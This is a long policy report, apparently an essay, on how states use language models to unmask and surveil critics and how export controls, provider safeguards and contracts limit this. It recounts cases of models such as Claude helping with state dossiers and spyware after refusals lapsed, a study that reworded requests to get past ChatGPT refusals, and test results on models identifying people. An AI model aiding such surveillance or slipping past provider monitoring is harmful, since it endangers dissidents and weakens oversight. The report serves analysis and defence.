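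If S2T sold all of this as one product, the tools for breaking into phones would probably match the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software. Israel and Singapore both use lists containing that entry, so the company would need a licence to export it from either country. The profiling that Claude did matches none of the five entries. A vendor in the EU might still need a licence for it under Article 5, because the platform's main purpose is covert surveillance, even though the model inside it is general-purpose. But Article 5 doesn't bind companies in Israel or Singapore, and a vendor there could split the product and sell the profiling separately.

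### Geedge's customers abroad

Geedge Networks, the Chinese company whose researchers hoped to predict dissent, has supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, according to the documents leaked in 2025. Its equipment inspects traffic inside a country's internet network and blocks forbidden sites and VPNs. Its software can also map people's relationships from their traffic, which makes this the closest match for a Wassenaar entry among the four cases considered here. But China doesn't belong to the arrangement and is unlikely to stop the company from selling a version of China's own censorship system.

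Western governments can reach Geedge mainly through its suppliers. Amnesty International found that the system in Pakistan included components from Niagara Networks, an American company, and Thales, a French one. General networking parts like these are not specially designed for surveillance, so their makers may not need a licence to export them. EU sanctions ban European companies from sending monitoring equipment to Myanmar for use by its authorities, but they don't bind a Chinese seller.

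Controls on chips may have hindered Geedge more than any control on surveillance technology, since its researchers complained of limited computing power. Those controls have since loosened. In January 2026, the United States began considering, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips Geedge had. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026) warned that friendlier relations between the two governments could give China easier access to such hardware. But a small model that only sorts posts by topic can run on one ordinary graphics card, which chip controls are unlikely to keep from a police department.

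### A subscription from abroad

The Chinese state security bureau that had Claude write briefings on activists exchanged text with Anthropic's servers and never received a copy of the model. SIPRI compared governments' rules and found that they disagree about whether giving someone this kind of access to software is an export. In Germany, a company may need one licence to put controlled software on a server outside the EU and another to give a user there access to it. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom look at where the user is. The United States generally doesn't count access as an export if the provider encrypts the software to a set standard. That exception doesn't apply if the user is on the Entity List or the server is in a country under an arms embargo.

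These differences hardly matter yet for a chatbot, because they concern controlled software and the lists don't cover general-purpose models. Article 5 doesn't fit either, because Anthropic developed Claude for work such as coding, writing and research, and covert surveillance was not its main purpose. The bureau turned it into a surveillance tool by adding its own prompt, report template and list of websites to scrape after the provider had supplied the model.

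Sanctions reach further than export controls. US sanctions on Iran cover services, so an American company can't lawfully sell a language model subscription to Iran's security services, and an Iranian officer who wants one has to hide who he is. No equivalent ban covers China's police as a whole or Mali's intelligence service. A consultant in Bamako used a subscription to build Lakana 360 for the Malian service. Some providers refuse customers in more countries than the law requires.

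### A downloaded model

Export licensing is designed for sellers who know their buyers. Someone who publishes an open-weight model puts the files online for anyone to download, and has no particular end user to name on an application. The Wassenaar list exempts software in the public domain, meaning software that people can obtain and pass on without restriction, and American rules exclude most published software.

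An export control imposed after a model's release would not reach copies already downloaded. In 2025, OpenAI found Meta's Llama named in the code of a Chinese tool for monitoring foreign social media. If the United States restricted Llama now, the tool's operators could keep using their copy.

They could also switch to a Chinese model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, both open-weight, were among the five best configurations at naming people in AgentDoxx. American and European controls don't apply to a Chinese company that publishes a model it trained in China. Rules on future releases could still matter if American companies published much stronger models than Chinese ones, but they currently don't.

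### What happened to the spyware companies

Spyware is much easier to control than a language model because it has one purpose and few makers. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 companies selling surveillance tools in 31 countries, and 43 of those companies made spyware. Export licensing still failed to prevent some of the worst known abuses, because officials approved the sales. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO's exports of Pegasus, and Greece admitted licensing the export of Intellexa's rival product, Predator, to Madagascar.

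The United States then acted directly against the sellers, putting NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List in November 2021 and four companies in the Intellexa group in July 2023. Listing cuts off a company's American supplies and frightens its investors and customers, though the company can still sell spyware. Weeks after the NSO decision, Israel reportedly reduced the number of countries its cyber companies could sell to from 102 to 37. In 2024, the US Treasury went further by imposing sanctions on people and companies connected to Intellexa, freezing their American assets and barring Americans from dealing with them.

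German prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether FinFisher, a spyware maker based in Munich, had sold its product to Turkey without a licence. The company had reportedly moved part of its business to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after the arrangement added intrusion software to its control list. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the following year.

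Some American measures have not lasted, for differing reasons. In February 2024, the United States added Sandvine, a Canadian-founded company whose network equipment Egypt had used for censorship and surveillance, to the Entity List. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries. A listing ought to work this way, but this one didn't necessarily help the people under surveillance. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced an earlier system that Sandvine had supplied.

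Other reversals had more to do with politics. In 2023, the Biden administration took a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, listed over abuses in Xinjiang, off the Entity List to get Chinese cooperation against fentanyl. In August 2025, ICE revived a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon that the Biden administration had paused for review. That December, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, saying the three had taken steps to separate themselves from it. In May 2025, however, the Trump administration refused NSO's request to leave the Entity List.

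Putting a company on the Entity List can also leave its subsidiaries unrestricted. A rule extending the list's restrictions to firms majority-owned by listed companies took effect in September 2025. According to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025), the United States then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, with a possible extension.

### Controlling the service or the use

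A government could apply export controls to the service a company performs for a foreign security agency, whatever software the company uses. If an engineer in Lindhaven connected an ordinary language model to Kestria's national ID register and tuned it to match blogs to citizens, the engineer's work could need a licence even though the model would not.

Some countries already have rules of this kind. Germany has required licences for technical support of certain surveillance tools since 2015. Switzerland requires companies that provide security services abroad to notify the authorities, and bans services that would undermine its obligations under international law. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology, though the bill was aimed mainly at China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

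SIPRI calls export controls the "most effective and actively utilized" response to the spread of surveillance tools. A licensing system leaves a record of who sold what to whom, and a company that exports without applying can face prosecution. Controls could also fill a gap left by AI law. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI within the Union but doesn't stop a European company from exporting systems for those uses. Harrison and Wisniak point out that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention have broad exemptions for national security.

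A harder problem is proving what a tool contributed to an abuse. A dossier may be one of several things that led to an arrest, so its role is less obvious than that of a rifle used to shoot protesters. Since April 2025, EU criteria have required governments to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that an item might "facilitate" repression, even if the item doesn't carry out the repression itself. The criteria apply to dual-use exports to foreign armed forces and security services, so governments can more easily refuse a sale of profiling software that needs a licence.

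Industry has good reason to worry about broad wording. After the intrusion software entry was added in 2013, security researchers complained that it also covered tools they used to test networks and report flaws. Members did not add exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks until 2017. Similarly broad wording for language models would affect far more people, because almost any office program can help with surveillance.

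A rule based on the customer's purpose depends on the provider knowing that purpose, and an officer can subscribe with a private email address and never mention the police. If governments required providers to check the identity and work of every foreign customer, officers with false papers might get through, while exiles who avoid giving their names would lose access. Activists use AI too. At the Human Rights Foundation's 2026 Oslo Freedom Forum, they used AI agents to build more than 100 websites in two days, including projects documenting protests in Cuba. Bans on services can also cut off ordinary people. During the 2022 protests in Iran, the United States widened the exemptions in its sanctions so that Iranians could get more communication tools.

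Requiring licences only for work done specifically for police and intelligence agencies would avoid most of these burdens, since an exile group or a bakery has no need for a system that matches blogs to an ID register. The rule would cover a vendor like S2T if the vendor's own government adopted it. International commitments are narrower so far. The 27 states behind the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative against the misuse of hacking tools, agreed in 2025 to apply export controls to such tools. *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) describes the initiative's focus as spyware, hackers for hire and software flaws. The agreement is voluntary, and Israel, home to 11 of the 43 spyware makers, has not endorsed it.

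Even a good control on services would miss work that a state can do without foreign engineers. If one of Kestria's own officers uses a model available by subscription to write the code that connects to the ID register, only the provider could notice from outside, and no outsider could if the model was downloaded.

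## What can model providers detect and stop?

An officer who builds a surveillance system with a subscription language model sends every request to the provider's computers. The provider can refuse the request, close the account or warn others, and it may be the only outsider who knows that the system exists. The best public record of how well this works is a report Anthropic published in September 2026. Its surveillance chapter describes ten cases the company found between January and July, but it can't show how many cases went unnoticed.

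### Rules on use and location

The large providers all restrict surveillance in their terms of use, with different exceptions. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveilling or profiling people without their consent, including compiling dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, bars customers from monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, and from doing national security or intelligence work that OpenAI has not approved. Google's policy of December 2024 bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows Google to make exceptions where it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm.

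The security service of the fictional state of Kestria would break any of the three sets of rules by asking a model who writes the blog Winter Pier. Such rules deter companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are unlikely to deter a state security bureau. The operators in all ten of Anthropic's cases broke them. The rules are mainly useful for giving the provider grounds to close an account.

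Providers also limit where they offer their models. Anthropic does not serve customers in China or Iran, and it banned the two Iranian units partly for breaking that rule. A location rule is simple to apply because the company doesn't have to prove that anyone misused the model. But some of the banned users had hidden their location with VPNs, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the online community anoni.net. The rule also doesn't exclude a vendor like S2T, which appears to be Israeli-Singaporean, because Anthropic sells Claude in Israel and Singapore.

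### What models refuse

In the September cases, Claude refused most reliably when users openly stated a harmful purpose. It refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from the Iranian actor building spyware. It also refused explicit requests in the Iranian and Syrian operations.

Safeguards were much less effective against work that looked ordinary. The Iranian units got help with much of their surveillance software, and the safeguards were applied less consistently to the rest of the spyware builder's work. A request for a program that takes a phone number and returns a name could come from a delivery company, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to programmers.

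Two failures in the Chinese police cases are harder to excuse. Claude at first refused to help the police academy student, but later did. It also helped another user in the same group of accounts over many sessions, and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic doesn't say which of the other two users this was, but both were producing daily reports on political subjects, which look nothing like routine programming. Anthropic says it is using these failures to train its models and design new safeguards.

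ChatGPT often helps with surveillance requests even when they are plainly worded. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) submitted 110 surveillance requests to the free public website between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and Hussain worded the other half to get around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the other 55. The two halves covered different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much the wording helped.

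Whether ChatGPT helped seemed to depend on the subject of the request. Among the plain requests, it helped with six of the seven about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship. This fits Anthropic's cases, where requests that looked like engineering got through more easily. However, ChatGPT helped with only two of the seven requests for automated surveillance workflows, which are also engineering. Groups of seven are too small to show whether engineering requests generally get through more easily.

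One answer began by declining to help identify dissidents, then described how a state would combine cameras, phone records and social media to find a protest's organisers. Hussain read all the answers by hand because a count of refusals would have missed this one.

These rates come from Hussain's own list of requests, and police officers might ask for different things. Hussain ran each request once, on a model version that OpenAI doesn't disclose. The plain requests asked for a paragraph or a piece of code, and an officer could find some of the same advice in a camera maker's brochure. The study measured only refusals, not the provider's other defences. Hussain stayed logged out and started a new session each time, so OpenAI had no account history to investigate.

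### Asking a model not to name people

Models seem to refuse even less often when asked to name someone. In AgentDoxx, the test built on artificial interviews, Wen and Li explicitly told every model to identify the person interviewed. Without any defence, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and two Gemini models named the right person in at least 95% of the 143 interviews that Wen and Li later used to test defences, so these models can rarely have refused. But an interview about someone's job doesn't look like a dissident's blog, and a model might be more cautious about identifying Winter Pier.

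Wen and Li then added an instruction not to identify anyone. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any other defence achieved. The models differed greatly in how well they followed the instruction.

| Model | Right names without the instruction | Right names with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (highest reasoning) | 95.1% | 0.0% |
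| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

Models that withheld the name had often still found it or revealed details about the person. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 answers, of which 989 withheld the name. In 37% of those 989, the name had already appeared in the model's search results. In 58%, the answer still described the person in some detail. One gave the person's field, job and two employers, enough for almost anyone to identify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave the right name, but its searches found it in 62% of the interviews, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting.

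An instruction like this could stop a model from naming someone by accident, as models did when Ko and colleagues asked them ordinary business questions. It would do little to stop someone who wants the name. A provider can build the instruction into its own chatbot, but customers who connect their own software to a model usually write their own instructions, and anyone who downloads a model controls all of its input.

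### Why unmasking looks like office work

Lermen and colleagues suggest that providers could monitor for attempts to unmask people and train models to refuse them, but they are pessimistic about providers' ability to detect and block such attempts. Each step of their method resembles ordinary work. A publicist might have a model summarise a writer's blog for a biography, and a recruiter might have one pick the best of 15 CVs. The search between these steps uses embeddings, which are calculated without any conversation in which a model could refuse.

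A provider may also see only part of the work, as in the Syrian operation, where other software collected the messages.

This pessimism seems justified for a single target. The search for Marta Velk, who writes Winter Pier, would be a tiny amount of traffic among millions of ordinary conversations. The pessimism is less convincing for large-scale unmasking. Police trying to identify the owners of 100,000 accounts would repeat the same few steps for each one, and the provider could notice the repetition even if every request looked innocent.

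The provider also has account information that no single request contains, such as how the customer pays and what else they ask for. Several users in the September cases gave themselves away by using government report templates and police jargon.

When the provider also runs the search tool, it can check what the model looks up. If the model searches for a person whose name is not in the user's text, it may be trying to identify someone. By a rough calculation from Wen and Li's figures, when GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified an interviewee, it had searched for that person's name about 70% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, but only about 15% of the time with reasoning off. The check would miss many identifications, and it would also flag a student asking who wrote an unsigned essay. Wen and Li argue that privacy tests should cover what an agent retrieves as well as what it answers,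 and that developers should test models for the ability to identify people before release.

### Finding the right accounts

Providers use automatic classifiers to decide which accounts to examine more closely. Few customers use a provider's models for state surveillance, so providers face the same base-rate problem as police searching for critics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and 100 of them belong to officers trying to unmask critics. A classifier that catches 90 of the officers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other customers would produce about 10,090 accounts to check. At an hour each, this would take five investigators about a year, and more than 99% of the people whose conversations they read would be innocent.

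Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, have proposed a way to narrow the search. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) suggest that companies look for the combination of monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their weaknesses and inferring their politics, instead of words associated with repression. If such a rule caught only 60 of the 100 officers but wrongly flagged one customer in 100,000, the provider would have about 160 accounts to check, and one investigator could check them in a month.

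The rule would probably have caught the Syrian operation, in which the actor used Claude to monitor Uyghurs, locate some of them and look for weaknesses such as money trouble. It might have caught S2T's platform, which sorted social media users by location and political leaning. But it would probably have missed the consultant in Mali and the Iranian unit in Qom, who mostly wanted software.

The rule would also flag some of the people it is meant to protect. A human rights group that investigates a militia may monitor its members' posts, work out where they filmed a video and infer whom they support. To tell this group from a police unit, the provider's staff would have to read the group's files, which might name witnesses. A wrongful ban could cut the group off from the model during an investigation.

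Anthropic recently introduced classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons. For surveillance, its report mostly describes new detection methods based on operations the company has already found. These methods should work best when the same actor returns or another behaves similarly.

### Bans and sharing

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to each of the ten surveillance cases. The effect of a ban depends on how far the user's work has progressed. S2T lost access to Claude while its platform was still a pilot. Mali's Lakana 360 kept working after the ban because it already ran on local machines.

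Pundyk and colleagues credit Anthropic with repeatedly stopping operations before large-scale deployment, which seems generous for surveillance. S2T's platform is the only one Anthropic describes as a pilot. By the time of the bans, the unit in Qom had released its Firefox extension, and a Chinese state security bureau was producing daily briefings and had a manual for colleagues who wanted to do the same.

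Banned users can also come back under new names or move to another company. Companies need to share what they know because each sees only its own customers. In a case that did not involve surveillance, a tip from OpenAI about an actor who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya, and Anthropic removed the operation's account. Anthropic also gave technical details of S2T's activity to partners who track surveillance vendors, and shared its findings on the Iranian spyware with other companies and public bodies.

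Telling the authorities is most useful when the authorities are not the customer. In Mali, the platform was for the state's own intelligence service.

Reporting users to the police can also harm people who have done nothing serious. In a case described by Common Dreams, Anthropic told police that a user had threatened to kill everyone at the company, but didn't give them the transcripts that would have let them judge how serious the threat was. Police did not arrest the user, who later said it was a joke. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic, which could face liability if it didn't report a threat and someone committed a crime. He also thinks AI companies will face more pressure to report people as public dislike of the companies grows. That pressure could lead a company to report a dissident whose angry draft reads like a threat.

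### Warning people and keeping evidence

The Citizen Lab researchers also want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a threat separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. They base their recommendations on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which companies should address the harm they are involved in. Their other main proposals are that companies warn people whom a state has targeted and keep evidence for later court cases.

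Google and Apple already notify users when they believe state-backed hackers have attacked them. An AI company has a harder task because the people in a dossier are often not its customers, and it may have no way to contact them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend notifying whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. A warning to Uyghurs in Syria that a Chinese-speaking operator was posing as a friendly contact might have helped some avoid being recruited.

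A provider that has the usernames of targeted accounts may be able to get their owners warned individually. An Iranian unit used Claude to pick 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Anthropic could give such a list to the platform, which could message the owners without anyone having to identify them. Neither the researchers nor Anthropic describes this arrangement, but it would suit pseudonymous critics better than a public notice.

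A vague warning that an unnamed state is interested in a community could help the security service by frightening people into silence. In the researchers' earlier interviews, people who had faced threats from states described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or withdrawn from activism. A useful warning would describe what the operators collected and how they approached people, so that readers could decide what to change.

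Evidence matters because some cases of digital repression have led to physical harm, and then to lawsuits and criminal investigations. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), reports that the researchers want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including data that points to who was responsible. In the Saudi case at Twitter, such records let investigators reconstruct which accounts Ali Alzabarah had opened, and when.

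An AI company that kept copies of every dossier it found would hold some of the most sensitive files on dissidents, and governments could try to steal or subpoena them. Saudi Arabia recruited people inside Twitter because the company held information about the government's critics. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains contested. A company could reduce the risk by keeping information about the operator and deleting the details of the people targeted, though a victim who later sued might need those details to prove the case.

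Outsiders also find it hard to compare companies. The researchers expect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI see similar operations, but the companies have no common format for reporting them. If each company stated how many operations it had found, how long they had run, what its models had refused and whether it had warned anyone, readers could tell whether a short report meant that there was little misuse or that the company had not looked hard for it. As of November 8, 2026, anoni.net had found no public response to the proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

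### When the user switches to an open-weight model

A banned user can download a model instead. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans became too much trouble. Klein did not say how many had moved or how well the replacements worked.

An open-weight model would be good enough for much of the work in these cases, since summarising articles and filling in templates requires no unusual ability. Open-weight models also did well at naming people in AgentDoxx, and Wen and Li warn that a provider's safeguards may no longer work once someone runs a model independently. Some customers rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which could monitor their use, but a security service with its own servers doesn't need to rent one.

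The best closed models are still better at identifying careful targets, as Anthropic's hardest account-linkage tasks showed. Keeping states away from the strongest models may therefore help cautious critics like Marta most. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could reflect better safeguards, or officers writing daily reports may not have needed such strong models.

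The protection is temporary because the Kestrian service can try again on Marta's old posts with next year's open-weight models. Those models could catch up sooner if someone trains them on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. In the period Anthropic's report covers, the only misuse case involving Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation.

A provider that drives officers off its service also loses the ability to observe them. The most detailed public account of China's "cyber special operations" exists because one person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and OpenAI read them. An officer who moves to a downloaded model can't expose an operation this way, and others learn from every published case to be more careful.

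A provider could delay a ban to learn more, but its model would keep helping the user write files on real people in the meantime. The case for waiting is weakest when the user is building software, because the finished system can run without the provider.

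## What happens when the government is the provider's customer?

When a government agency buys a language model openly, the provider knows who the customer is, has agreed to the work and earns money from it. If the agency then uses the model to identify critics, the provider may be unable to see it, and cutting the agency off risks punishment by the government. These problems became public in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over whether a contract could rule out mass surveillance of Americans.

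### A model on a closed network

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin described this arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the parties disputed very little of her account.

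Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring software can't block a request. By contrast, Anthropic caught the Chinese and Iranian accounts because it could study their prompts.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit, so if an analyst had given Claude Gov an American blogger's posts and asked who wrote them, only the model could have refused.

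### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

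Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's objection in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei also told the Pentagon by email that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Ko and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports that worry, because Claude 4.5 usually matched a person across two tables when asked only an ordinary business question.

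Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW. It objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that call.

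On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

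The law Hegseth first cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive national security system. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, a loss that no officer it has banned for misuse could inflict.

### Two courts and two laws

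The government relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The government argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but retreated from that claim during the case. Lin also thought the officials' behaviour didn't fit their stated fears. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a deal. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

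Her ruling restricts what the government may do to a company that insists on limits on surveillance. It doesn't oblige any agency to accept those limits, since it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation, which was made under a 2018 supply chain law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no constitutional violation and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April,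 it had stressed that judges should be slow to manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

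The government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Unless a higher court intervenes, Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors remain blocked, though the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems.

### What the other companies accepted

xAI accepted the standard that Anthropic had refused and agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

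OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, the day of Trump's order, and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", but that wording would not obviously cover a public blog.

After public criticism, the two sides added wording on March 2 that bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", even with data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

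Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". A government lawyer could read that as permitting mass surveillance if a person supervises it. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It must also help adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

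### What "any lawful use" lets through

A contract clause that allows any lawful use restricts an agency no more than the law does. US law mostly lets officials read public posts and buy data without a warrant, and the limits on combining the two are unsettled, so the agency's own lawyers would decide whether unmasking a critic is lawful. The demands for critics' names under customs law show how broadly an agency can read its own powers.

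Adding an exception for surveillance helps in some cases but not others. No court has interpreted these clauses, so the table below gives only a plain reading of their words.

| Task | "Any lawful use" alone | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify one anonymous American blogger from public posts | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed, because one person is not "mass" surveillance | Unclear, because a single identification may not count as surveillance |
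| Identify the owners of 100,000 American accounts | Allowed if lawful | Barred | Barred if deliberate |
| Use purchased phone data to find out which Americans attended protests | Allowed if lawful | Barred if done on a large scale | Barred if deliberate |
| Identify a foreign critic living abroad | Allowed if lawful | Allowed | Allowed |

Anonymity makes any limit based on nationality hard to apply. An analyst who doesn't know who writes a blog doesn't know whether the writer is American, and can find out only by identifying the writer, which the clause might forbid. If the writer turns out to be American, the analyst can say that the surveillance was not intentional.

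Tech Policy Press raises a similar question about Americans whose data is in large datasets. EFF points out that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental to foreign surveillance. A stricter clause could require analysts to treat an account as American until they have evidence that it isn't.

None of these exceptions would protect Marta Velk, the fictional Kestrian exile who blogs as Winter Pier. She is not American, and Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. If Kestria were an American ally, a US agency could find her name and pass it to Kestria without violating the surveillance clauses.

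The contracts also do not bind the Department of Homeland Security, which sent those customs-law demands and is the more relevant department for many American critics. It had access to Anthropic's tools until its leadership ordered them blocked after Trump's directive, but nothing in the court record suggests that it used them to unmask anyone.

### Models inside contractors' products

Agencies often use a model without dealing with the company that made it, because a contractor connects the model to its own databases and interface and sells them the result. Federal contractors were using Claude by 2024, a year before Anthropic signed its first direct contract with the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article by the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon also got Claude Gov through partners' platforms.

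When an agency uses a model through a contractor's product, any limit on surveillance has to be included in two agreements, one between the provider and the contractor and another between the contractor and the agency. An analyst using the finished product may never have seen the provider's terms.

It can be risky for a provider to ask a contractor how the government is using its model. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon gave this as one of its reasons for distrusting the company. The court record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Other providers may decide it is safer not to ask.

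A contractor can also replace the model. After the designation, one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. If a provider objected to unmasking, a company selling social media search tools to immigration agents could do the same or install an open-weight model, whose use no provider would oversee, and the agents might not notice the change.

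### Who should set the limits

Voters choose the people who command the military and can remove them, but they don't elect the heads of AI companies. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure of what it can rely on. An owner with the power to forbid the government to use a model for surveillance of Americans could also stop it from using the model to investigate the owner's friends.

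Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell something is not the same as governing. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, and did, while Amodei offered to help it switch. A use can also be lawful without voters having approved it. Congress has never decided that agencies should be able to use AI to link purchased data to millions of people. The House bill to restrict these data purchases never got a Senate vote.

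The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. They disagree about whether a company can sell a model while keeping some uses off limits, and about what the government may do if a company tries. The Pentagon has a good case for insisting on its own terms as a buyer, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, because that ban made no weapon or database safer.

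If one company refuses to supply a capability, the state can still get it from competitors that agree to. The refusal can still draw attention to the terms, and OpenAI tightened its wording only after its deal came under scrutiny. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown welcomed the change but wrote that people should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

### Checking use on a classified network

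With Claude Gov, only the customer can detect a breach of the terms. OpenAI argues that its arrangement is safer because the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs the classifiers, and staff with security clearances follow the work. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. OpenAI is right that a limit is more useful when the provider can check whether the customer is following it.

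But those checks have weaknesses too. Unmasking looks like office work, so a classifier may miss it. Employees with security clearances who noticed it could not simply tell the public. Before ending the contract, OpenAI would have to consider what happened to Anthropic. And if its staff decided which searches were acceptable, the complaint about unelected companies would also apply to them.

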